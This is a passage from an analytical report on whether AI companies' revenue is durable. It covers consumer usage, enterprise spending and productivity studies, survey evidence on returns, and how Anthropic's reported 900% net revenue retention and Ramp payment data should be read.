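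Combining these estimates with the companies' own totals gives a rough idea of how often people return. ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users that month and 440 million on an average day, so the average weekly user must have opened it on about 3.4 days of the week (440 × 7 ÷ 900). Gemini's monthly total was between the 650 million of October 2025 and the 950 million of July 2026, which implies that the average monthly user opened it on only three or four days of the month.

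The Gemini estimate is less reliable because app data may miss people who reach Gemini elsewhere on their phones. It is also old, and Google said in July that Gemini's daily users had tripled in a year. But the estimates would have to be very wrong for the two audiences to be equally attached to their apps.

OpenAI said in the spring that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next-largest AI app. It also said people spent four times as much time in ChatGPT as in the next-largest app, and four times as much as in all other AI apps combined. Both time figures can be true only if people spend very little time in AI apps outside the top two, which suggests that the figures are heavily rounded or leave out a good deal of AI use.

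Surveys count people rather than accounts, so someone with several accounts is counted only once. In February 2026, the polling firm Gallup asked 23,717 US employees how often they used AI at work. Half used it at least occasionally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. But only 28% used it at least a few times a week and 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The survey is independent evidence that AI use is widespread, but it also suggests that most workers don't yet depend on it.

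### What heavy free use does support

A person who opens ChatGPT three or four days a week has a habit, even if they don't pay for it. That is better evidence of lasting interest than a registered account or a single click on a new button in Word. Regular use is weaker evidence of loyalty, since a free user can switch to a rival's free tier. The developer also has to pay for every answer that free users receive.

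OpenAI can earn money from the habit by selling advertising. An advertising run-rate of $3 billion is about $2.70 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't subscribe. Meta took in about $49 for each of its daily users in 2024, nearly all of it from advertising. The comparison is rough, because daily users are worth more than weekly ones and the $3 billion comes from a busy shopping season. Still, OpenAI's advertising revenue has a lot of room to grow if users put up with the adverts and advertisers find them effective.

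Free users may also start to pay. If another 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users subscribed at $20 a month, OpenAI would gain 12 million subscribers and $2.9 billion a year, almost as much as the whole advertising business. But people with paid plans seem to use AI more for work. In a survey behind Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, 38% of employed people on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for themselves and 76% of those whose employer paid. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether paid access leads people to use AI for work or the other way round. If people pay because they need AI for work, free users who mostly use it for personal tasks may never subscribe at $20.

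## Is the spending experimental, or does it repay the buyer?

Employers have a more direct reason than individuals to pay for AI, since it can save them money or help them sell more. But a company can spend heavily on AI for a year or two without knowing whether AI is doing either.

### Reasons why spending might not recur

Each of these reasons for buying would leave different traces later:

| Reason for buying | What would follow if it explained much of the revenue |
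|---|---|
| Innovation budget, which a company sets aside for trying new technology | Spending drops at the start of a financial year, when departments have to pay from their own budgets |
| Pilot, a trial with a fixed end | Many small accounts close within a year, and companies that tested several suppliers keep one or none |
| Promotional price, such as a discount or free credits | Use falls sharply in the month when the offer ends |
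| Orders from management to use AI | Use falls once managers stop tracking it, but staff finish about as much work as before |
| Fear of falling behind | Companies spend more without measuring results, then cut back together once a prominent rival does |

Experimental spending can become permanent. If a company runs ten pilots at $5,000 a month each, ends eight that failed and expands the other two to $50,000 a month each, its spending doubles even though most of the pilots failed.

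Companies already pay for some AI from outside their innovation budgets. *Enterprises risk undermining AI returns* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Nauman Abbasi of the research firm Gartner, who calls AI "an enterprise funding priority" that is outgrowing experimentation budgets.

Orders from management inflated use at some large companies. Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* (张) reports that Amazon dropped its ranking after finding that employees were using computing power just to raise their rank. Neither company seems to have published how much its token use fell afterwards.

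Fear of falling behind is harder to detect, because an executive who fears rivals and one who expects large gains both raise the budget. In a Gartner survey of 203 chief executives and other senior managers, 44% struggled to show stakeholders a financial return on AI, but 75% planned to increase technology investment, according to 凤凰网's *Gartner：多数CEO难量化AI回报，但近四分之三仍决定继续加大技术投入* (2026). At least 19% therefore planned to invest more in technology while struggling to show a return on AI.

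### Peloton and Zoom after the pandemic

Real demand can be temporary. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes with online classes, sold about $3.1 billion of equipment in the year to June 2021, when many gyms were closed. Two years later, its annual equipment sales had fallen to $1.1 billion because people who wanted a bike had already bought one. Over the same two years, Peloton's subscription revenue nearly doubled to $1.7 billion because many owners kept paying for classes.

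Sales at the video-call company Zoom rose from $0.6 billion in the year to January 2020 to $4.1 billion two years later, then grew by only 14% in total over the next three years. Zoom kept its revenue, but its shares lost more than 80% of their peak value because investors had paid for growth.

AI revenue could be one-time or recurring, depending on what customers use AI for. A company that pays for an agent to rewrite its old software needs to do so only once, like a Peloton customer buying a bike, while a company whose programmers use an agent every day may keep paying, like a Zoom subscriber.

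### A company that doubled its programmers' output

Software development is the best place to look for gains, since programmers are heavy users of AI and leave detailed records of their work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief had set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year by using AI. He measured output in merged pull requests. (A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer proposes for the product, usually after colleagues have checked it.)

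The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at once in early 2026, so the researchers can't tell whether AI caused it.

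The developers do not seem to have gamed the target. They could have done so by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that the company later undid did not rise. Output changed little when the target was announced and grew as each developer used AI more, which suggests that the developers weren't using AI just to please their managers.

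The company checked the code less carefully. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review spread. Some defects may therefore appear only later.

The study also includes rare data on one Anthropic customer's spending. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold over the same period, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

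Even so, $856 is small next to a programmer's pay. Suppose a developer costs the company $15,000 a month in salary and overheads, and is worth at least that much. If AI adds 46% more pull requests of equal value, the gain is worth $6,900 a month, or eight times the bill. Ignoring the cost of review, the company would break even if the extra pull requests were worth only an eighth as much as ordinary ones. On these assumptions, it could tolerate a large price rise, though it might still switch to a cheaper rival.

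Most companies probably gain less than this one. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, set no spending limits and had a lot of new code. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Many banks and insurers run on much older code than that.

### Why more code may not mean more software

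In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a comparison developer from the same year might have been using AI privately.

The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. For developers who adopted all three, the effects shrank at each step towards a finished product:

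| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to the steps that still depend on people, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and managing the release.

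They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage, meaning that neither can easily replace the other. A simplified example shows what this implies. Let *A* be the amount of work that AI does and *H* the amount that people do, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* doubles and *H* stays the same, output rises by 21%. A tenfold increase in *A* raises output by 26%, and no amount of AI work can raise it further. The first doubling provides most of the benefit, so a company that keeps buying tokens without changing how its people work soon gets almost nothing from the additional tokens.

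Companies can ease the bottleneck by automating the later stages too. The company that He and colleagues studied, for example, raised the share of pull requests with an automated review from about 19% to 84%. Automating reviews makes the tokens used in earlier stages more useful, and the company must also buy more tokens for the reviews.

A buyer who cares about finished software should be willing to pay for 30% more releases, not 180% more activity. If a developer who costs $15,000 a month becomes 30% more valuable, the gain is $4,500 a month. That covers a bill of $856, but not the $7,500 per employee that the most AI-intensive companies spent each month, according to Ramp data cited by Landymore.

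The gain could also be zero if nobody wants the additional software. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. They found more new apps in some of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any. A start-up that builds such an app with AI may never earn back what it spent on tokens.

The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of what Anthropic's enterprise customers build. Such software can pay for itself without attracting any new users. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*).

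### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

The most widely quoted evidence against corporate AI is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. It put corporate investment in generative AI at $30–40 billion and concluded that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". The report unsettled stock markets that August, but Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) explains that its findings were narrower than the verdict on AI as a whole that investors took it to be.

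The researchers reviewed over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, according to PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail*. The leaders surveyed at conferences were not a random sample of business, and the interviews covered few organisations. If the 5% success rate came from those 52 organisations, it would represent about three of them, and sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

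The definition of success was demanding and not quite consistent. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes a passage saying that 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value, while the vast majority had no measurable effect on profit and loss. That figure is for pilots, but the headline is about organisations. A company with one success in 20 pilots has a 95% pilot failure rate but still gets a return. The definition would also exclude a pilot that saved $200,000, and a company that never measured its savings would have no effect to report.

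The 95% also includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Of all the organisations in the study, 60% had evaluated specialised AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into full use, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. A much larger share, about 40%, had deployed general chatbots such as ChatGPT. NANDA also has a stake in the subject, since it develops technology for networks of AI agents and attributes many of the failures to tools that can't learn from feedback.

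The failure of specialised tools doesn't necessarily hurt model developers. The Law Gazette reports that one corporate lawyer in the study preferred a $20-a-month consumer product to the $50,000 contract-analysis tool her employer had installed. Both products may well run on the same kind of model. Her preference is good evidence that the cheaper product is useful, but her subscription would bring a developer only $240 a year.

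Newer surveys give very different success rates, depending on how strictly they define success. Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026) asked technology chiefs about the value of their AI tools. *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully* (Gross, 2026) reports other Gartner data on whether companies had expanded AI beyond trials. McKinsey asked 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about operating profit and their own productivity.

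| Source | Test | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|
| MIT NANDA, 2025 | Pilot had a measurable effect on profit and loss | 5% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | AI provided at least 5% of operating profit, and "significant" value | 6% |
| Gartner | AI tools had brought significant value so far | 13% |
| Gross | Company had scaled AI successfully | Under 25% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | AI had added something to operating profit | 37% |
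| Tinkoff and colleagues | AI had improved the respondent's own productivity | 80% |

These are mostly managers' opinions, and both Gartner and McKinsey sell advice on how to use AI better. But the gap between the last two rows resembles what Demirer and colleagues found in software, where individuals gain a lot but much less of the gain reaches the company's results.

### How many businesses use AI

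Official surveys cover ordinary businesses, including small ones that consultants would not interview. Between 17% and 20% of US firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Large firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms that used AI accounted for 32% of employment.

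Individuals report more use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Some of these people probably use it without their employer's knowledge, or work for a firm whose survey respondent didn't think of a chatbot as business use.

Part of the jump in the Census Bureau's measure of AI use by firms, from about 9% in the middle of 2025 to 18% at the end of the year, comes from a change in the survey question. The bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes.

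Firms have become better at predicting their own AI use since 2023, when they expected much faster growth than occurred. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The total shows no sign that firms that tried AI are giving it up in large numbers, as we would expect by now if it were a passing fashion.

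However, the surveys measure whether a firm uses AI, not how much it spends. A bakery that writes its adverts with a free chatbot counts as much as a bank that spends $10 million on tokens. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of US firms using AI rose by about a sixth, while Anthropic's revenue rose almost sixfold. Anthropic also sells abroad and won customers from rivals, but most of its growth must have come from companies that already used AI and began spending far more on it. Those companies could also greatly reduce their spending without giving up AI.

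### Companies that cap AI use and companies that spend more

By June 2026, several large companies had gone from urging staff to use AI to rationing it. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, and that Meta, Uber and Walmart also restrained spending. Uber had used up its AI coding budget for the year by April, then capped each employee at $1,500 a month for each tool, according to 张. One of its executives had complained that the productivity gains weren't clear enough to justify the cost. In October, Apple reportedly cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200 (Blake, 2026, *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*).

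These limits are still high. Uber's is nearly twice the $856 that the average developer spent at the company that He and colleagues studied, and Apple's new allowance comes to about $4,200 over 21 working days. The limits would stop someone like the employee who, by Landymore's account, spent more than $150,000 in a month, but most users would never reach them. Such caps are consistent with the slow third-quarter growth in spending by Anthropic's five largest customers, but a company that allows a programmer $18,000 a year for one tool is no longer just experimenting.

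Databricks, which sells data software, does not cap its engineers' AI spending, according to 张. Other companies save money without using AI less. Blake reports that AT&T sent work to cheaper models, which cut the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56%. Such a buyer may be getting an excellent return while paying the leading developers less.

AI budgets were still growing at 92% of organisations in Gartner's August survey of 150 finance executives, Gibson reports. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to invest more over the next year, while 20% said operating costs had constrained their use of AI.

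The size of the increases matters more than how common they are. Technology chiefs surveyed by Gartner expected funding for AI agents to rise by an average of 31.8% in 2027. That would be excellent growth for most products, but it is much slower than Anthropic's, whose revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If customers keep to such plans, AI revenue could last but still grow too slowly to satisfy investors, as Zoom's did.

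AI spending also has to fit within total IT budgets, which Gartner expects to grow by only 3.7%. If a company spends 10% of its IT budget on agents and raises that spending by 31.8%, agents take up 3.2 of the 3.7 percentage points of budget growth, and spending on everything else has to shrink after inflation.

Gibson reports that 54% of the finance executives intended to fund higher AI spending partly by cutting administrative and sales staff and costs. Companies may not achieve these savings. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had. If companies overestimate the savings again, some will have to increase their total budgets or spend less on AI.

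### Missing benefits or late ones

Pessimists can argue that after several years of spending on AI, most companies still can't find the benefit in their profits, and that finance departments will eventually cut what they can't justify. Gartner already advises technology chiefs to end any AI project that doesn't show business value within 90 days.

Optimists reply that new technology often pays off late. They compare AI with the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s. Those computers raised productivity only once firms had also reorganised their work and trained their staff. Companies kept buying them throughout that period, so buyers don't necessarily cut spending when measured gains are weak. But not all the early sellers benefited. Wang Laboratories, a leading maker of office computers, went bankrupt in 1992.

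A benefit can also take time to appear in company accounts. Suppose a firm makes a profit of $20 million a year and employs 100 programmers at $15,000 a month each. It spends $856 a month per programmer on AI, or about $1 million a year in total, and they become 20% more productive, which is worth $3.6 million a year. If they use the time to build features that customers will start paying for next year, this year's profit falls to about $19 million, and an executive asked whether AI had added to profit would correctly answer no.

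If the benefits of AI are only delayed, more organisations should eventually report them, but McKinsey's results show no such increase between 2025 and 2026. Among organisations using AI, the share that had scaled it across the business rose from 38% to 44%, while the share reporting any contribution to operating profit stayed at about 37%. The optimists' best answer is that much of the spending is very recent. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when McKinsey ran its survey, and few projects from that spring could have affected annual profits by June.

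Whether the spending repays buyers depends largely on how long they are willing to wait. Abbasi warns that finance chiefs' "rigid 12-month payback demands" could end projects too early. The company that He and colleagues studied needed ten months to double its programmers' output, even with keen staff and no spending limits. A slower company with a 12-month deadline might cancel a project that would have repaid it in the second year.

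## Do customers stay, and do they spend more?

A company that decides AI isn't worth the price will eventually spend less on it or stop buying. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, PitchBook's Rolfes told Morningstar that outsiders needed to know the company's user retention and contract lengths to work out where it earned its money. The filing includes a retention figure of about 900%, which is easy to misread.

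### Three ways to measure retention

Retention measures cover the customers a firm had at an earlier date and exclude any who joined later. Suppose a developer had 100 customers a year ago, each paying $1,000 a month. Ten have since left, 20 spend half as much, 40 spend the same and 30 spend twice as much. In the formulas below, *a* is what a customer paid at the earlier date and *b* is what the same customer pays now.

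| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | Customers lost ÷ customers at the start | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
| Gross revenue retention | Sum of the smaller of *a* and *b* ÷ sum of *a* | $80,000 ÷ $100,000 = 80% |
| Net revenue retention | Sum of *b* ÷ sum of *a* | $110,000 ÷ $100,000 = 110% |

Gross retention uses the smaller of each customer's two payments so that one customer's increase can't cancel out another's decrease. The developer in the example lost $20,000 a month, half from customers who left and half from customers who cut back. That loss doesn't show in net retention because the 30 customers who doubled their spending added $30,000.

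Customer churn is a poor measure under consumption pricing, because customers can stop spending without cancelling. If a company cuts its spending from $50,000 a month to $50, it still counts as a customer, although the developer has lost 99.9% of its revenue from that company.

### Reading a cohort table

A cohort table shows whether newer customers behave like older ones. Each row follows the customers who started in one quarter. The amounts here are invented, in millions of dollars:

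| Customers who started in | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Quarter 2 | | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| Quarter 3 | | | 40 | 24 |
| Quarter 4 | | | | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 29 | 64 | 127 |

The firm is growing by signing up customers who are less and less likely to stay. Total revenue, in the bottom row, at least doubles every quarter until the last, when it nearly doubles. The first row is also encouraging, because those customers' spending fell a little and then settled at $9 million. But each new group keeps less of its spending after one quarter than the group before it: 90% for the first, 75% for the second and 60% for the third. Most of the firm's revenue now comes from the newest group, which hasn't yet had time to leave.

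a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* found a similar decline for individual AI models. About 40% of the users who took up Claude 4 Sonnet at its launch in May 2025 were still using it by the fourth month, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about as many of its June users. Nearly all of those who first tried Gemini 2.5 Pro that September or October soon disappeared. The explanation a16z offers is that the first users had a job that the new model was the first to do well, whereas later users were still shopping around.

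These numbers exaggerate how many customers an AI company loses, because they count someone who moves from one Claude model to the next as a customer lost by the first model. The data come from OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection, so its users can switch unusually easily. a16z, a venture capital firm, has invested in both OpenRouter and OpenAI.

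### Two ways to reach 900%

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at 30 September 2026, according to both the original prospectus and the amendment Rijo describes. On the usual definition, this means that for every $100 customers paid a year earlier, the same group now paid about $900, counting those who had left or cut back.

Analysts had expected much less. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated 140% in June, with an upper bound of 170%. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, so at 140%, the customers of a year earlier would have provided only 11% of it and new customers the rest. If the 900% figure compares those two quarters and covers all customers, the earlier customers provided about 73% of the revenue, or $12.4 billion of the $17 billion, and accounted for most of the growth.

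It is much harder to tell how many customers Anthropic lost along the way. Suppose 100 customers each paid $1 a year ago. Two quite different histories produce 900%:

| | 40 customers leave | All customers stay |
|---|---|---|
| What customers pay now | 60 pay $15 each | 10 pay $81 each and 90 pay $1 each |
| Revenue now | $900 | $900 |
| Net revenue retention | 900% | 900% |
| Gross revenue retention | 60% | 100% |
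| Customer churn | 40% | 0% |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 1.7% | 9% |

Neither firm's revenue is clearly more durable. The first loses 40% of its customers in a year, but all those who stay use the product far more than before. The second keeps all its customers, but ten of them provide 90% of its revenue, and the other 90 have not increased their spending.

Anthropic's 900% net retention therefore shows that some customers greatly increased their spending, but it is almost no evidence of how much business the company lost. If 100 customers had spent $100 in total, and then 99 left and the last one spent $900, net retention would still be 900%. Gross retention would show the losses, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published it.

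Net retention also weights customers by what they pay. According to Sacra, about 40 million customers below the $100,000 threshold provided 26% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, so many of them could leave with little effect on the 900% figure. Anthropic may also cause some losses itself, because it can cut off customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that such customers brought in 5–7% of revenue, or roughly $2 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

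Net retention also depends on which periods are compared, especially for a firm growing this fast. If a customer starts in August 2025 and pays $1,000 every month, comparing September 2025 with September 2026 gives net retention of 100%. Comparing the two full years ending in those months gives 600%, because the customer paid for only two months of the first year. Anthropic earned half of its revenue for the year to September 2025 in the last three months of that year, so comparing full years could raise its retention substantially without any customer using Claude more. The data company Snowflake limits this effect by including only customers who were already using its product in the first month of the earlier year.

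### How Snowflake's retention fell

Snowflake is a useful comparison because it also charges by use. Its customers store data on its platform and pay for the computing they use to analyse it.

| Year to January | Net revenue retention | Product revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 168% | $0.6 billion |
| 2022 | 178% | $1.1 billion |
| 2023 | 158% | $1.9 billion |
| 2024 | 131% | $2.7 billion |
| 2025 | 126% | $3.5 billion |

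A new Snowflake customer typically moves its data over in stages, so its bill rises steeply for a year or two. Once all the data has moved, the bill grows only as fast as the customer's need for analysis. As the company matured, a larger share of its revenue came from customers who had finished moving. Many of them also looked for savings in 2022 and 2023, when businesses everywhere were trying to cut their cloud bills.

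Revenue tripled while retention fell from 178% to 126% over three years, so the fall didn't mean that customers were leaving. Retention fell to lower levels at some usage-priced firms. At Twilio, which charges for text messages and calls from its customers' software, net retention fell from about 137% in 2020 to about 103% in 2023, and growth nearly stopped.

Anthropic's net retention of 900% has to fall as well. For the company to repeat it, its present customers would have to pay about $153 billion in the third quarter of 2027 alone. In *AI spending patterns*, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz put net retention for the top quarter of software companies at around 125% in 2024. If Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending at that rate from October's run-rate of $81 billion, they would be paying about $200 billion a year by late 2030, well short of the $345 billion or more that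 PitchBook thought Anthropic would need that year.

Snowflake may not be a good guide to how fast the decline will come. Moving a database takes months, whereas a programmer can start giving an agent ten times as much work within a week. AI customers may therefore reach their full level of use sooner than Snowflake's did, unless they keep finding more uses for new models.

### What card payments and invoices add

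The best outside evidence on business customers comes from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and software for paying bills. Its AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as an AI customer in any month it pays for an AI product. Ramp also sells a tool for managing spending on tokens, so it benefits when finance departments worry about their AI bills.

Ramp reported that 56.8% of its business customers paid for AI in October 2026, up from 43.8% in September 2025. Its customers are not typical of US firms, since the October share is about three times what the Census Bureau found among all US firms earlier in the year.

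Ramp economist Ara Kharazian found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that around 4% of business customers cancelled each month at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If that rate held for a year, 61% of customers (0.96¹²) would remain. That is close to the first history in the table above, in which 40 of 100 customers leave. Anthropic could quite easily have lost a large minority of its business customers in the same year that it reported the 900% figure.

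The rate probably doesn't hold for a year, though, because the least committed customers tend to leave first. Ramp also counts businesses rather than money, so a café that cancels a $20 subscription affects the rate as much as a bank that cancels. The share of revenue lost could be much lower than 4% a month if mainly small customers leave, or higher if large customers cut their use without cancelling.

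Growth in customer numbers can hide this turnover. Between August and September 2026, the share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic rose only slightly, from 43.5% to 43.8%. If 4% of Anthropic's customers were still leaving each month, about 1.7% of all businesses on Ramp would have stopped paying Anthropic and about 2% would have started.

Retention of AI products has improved. In Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025), Kharazian reports that barely half of the companies that subscribed to an AI product in 2022 were still subscribed at the end of the year, compared with more than 80% in 2024. He credits better products and the expectation among investors and executives that every firm should have an AI strategy, though that expectation could fade. The 80% figure may somewhat overstate retention, because a company that subscribed in October counted as retained after only a few months.

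Early releases of such data can mislead. In September 2026, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that monthly spending per employee at the top 1% of AI buyers had fallen by 9.7% in August, to $7,205. Kharazian warned that late transactions could change the figure, and they have since raised it to $8,568. The index now gives $9,568 for September. August's revised figure is higher than the $7,976 that Ramp had reported for July, so the stall in heavy users' spending that SaaStr found in Ramp's data may not have happened, unless Ramp has raised July's figure by as much. The top 1% can also include different firms each month, so these figures don't follow a fixed group of customers.

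Ramp's data covers large companies less well. When Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the index in April 2026, OpenAI objected that companies don't pay for its large deals by card, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). The index also includes invoices and bank transfers, but only those that go through Ramp, and the largest companies are less likely to pay their bills that way. A company that switches to buying Claude through Amazon's cloud may also appear to have cancelled.

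Consumer retention is even harder to measure. Research firms estimate it from anonymised card statements or emailed receipts and sell the results, mostly to investors. A subscription bought through an iPhone may appear on the statement only as a payment to Apple, and a person who replaces a lost card can be miscounted as having cancelled. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a cancellation rate for consumers. With 100 million paying subscribers, OpenAI needs 5 million new ones a month to avoid shrinking if 5% cancel each month, and 10 million if 10% do.

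### How easily customers can switch

The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* (2026) argues that large customers mostly buy through the API, which they can stop using without friction. The technical work of switching is easy. A programmer can often redirect requests to another company's model by changing a few lines of code, and services such as OpenRouter let them choose a different model from a list.

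A company that switches to another supplier's model has to test its product again, because instructions that work well with one model can work badly with another. An agent that uses dozens of internal tools needs more testing than a chatbot. The new supplier may also have to pass a security review, and programmers who like Claude Code may not welcome a replacement.

Few companies seem to have switched suppliers outright in 2025. In the middle of that year, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and Anthropic investor, surveyed companies that build with AI models. It found that 11% had changed supplier in the previous 12 months, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Menlo later surveyed 495 decision-makers at US enterprises and used the results to estimate that Anthropic had 40% of enterprise spending on model APIs and OpenAI 27%. That survey is one of the few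 sources on market share that AllMind could find before the prospectus. Menlo profits if other investors believe Anthropic is winning, so its estimates need support from elsewhere.

Many companies buy from several AI suppliers instead of choosing one. Okta, which sells software for logging in to workplace applications, examined anonymised log-ins at more than 20,000 organisations. In June 2026, most of them used more than one AI platform, and the share that used only one had fallen by 1.2 percentage points in a month. Okta has an interest in this result, because a company with many suppliers needs a neutral log-in system more. Its list of AI platforms also includes Microsoft 365, so a firm that uses Word and ChatGPT may count as using two AI platforms.

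Ramp's payment data are better evidence because they show who pays both leading developers. In January 2026, 79% of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI. For later months, the published figures give only the minimum share of businesses that paid both. In September, 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 84.4%, but only 55.9% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.5% of businesses must have paid both.

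| 2026 | Paid for any AI | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Paid both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 46.8% | 19.5% | 35.9% | 16% |
| April | 50.6% | 34.4% | 32.3% | At least 16.1% |
| September | 55.9% | 43.8% | 40.6% | At least 28.5% |

The April figures come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026), which adds that under 1% of businesses had paid Anthropic in the middle of 2023. The September row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Ramp changed how it tracks suppliers in June, as it explained in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

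Kharazian suggested in early 2026 that businesses might be trying Anthropic as a second supplier and would eventually settle on one. If so, the share paying both companies should have fallen, but it was probably much higher by September, when more than half of the businesses that paid for AI were paying both.

### Loyalty to AI and loyalty to one supplier

A company that uses two AI suppliers can shift spending from one to the other while remaining a customer of both. Suppose a bank spends $100,000 a month on OpenAI's models and $10,000 on Anthropic's, then moves $60,000 of that monthly spending from OpenAI to Anthropic. Neither firm has lost a customer, so this shift adds nothing to customer churn at either. Net revenue retention from the bank is 40% at OpenAI and 700% at Anthropic, even though the bank's total spending on AI hasn't changed.

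Some of Anthropic's 900% may come from this. Most of its business customers were also paying OpenAI in early 2026, and Sacra describes companies shifting work between the two whenever a new release changes which model is best. The same customers could move the work back. Kharazian inferred from the similar churn rates that businesses weren't replacing OpenAI with Anthropic. That is reasonable for whole accounts, but churn rates don't measure work shifted by customers who keep paying both companies.

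Data on tokens can. Ramp's token figures come from businesses that use its tool for managing AI bills, a sample that Ramp itself calls unrepresentative. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October 2026, Anthropic's share of their token spending jumped from 51.3% to 60.5%, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Combining the shares with Ramp's totals gives the change for each supplier:

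| Change over four weeks | Spending | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +28% | +46% |
| OpenAI | −14% | +27% |
| All suppliers | +8.9% | +37.1% |

Customers gave OpenAI's models about 27% more tokens to process than before, even though the nine-point swing might suggest they were leaving. They spent less because OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42%, through price cuts or a move to its cheaper models. (Ramp's figures don't fit together exactly, since 27% more tokens at that price would have reduced spending by 27%.) Anthropic's gain in this sample came mostly from additional work.

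Four weeks is also a short period for buyers whose spending varies so much. Ramp (2026) found that the AI costs of its biggest spenders jump by 50% or more about one month in four. But the direction matches the two developers' run-rates for October.

Customers have been much more loyal to AI in general. The share of businesses on Ramp that pay for it dipped in June and September 2025 and was flat in November, but it has risen 13 percentage points since September 2025. Cheap Chinese models haven't yet drawn many customers away either. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that demand for cheaper models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

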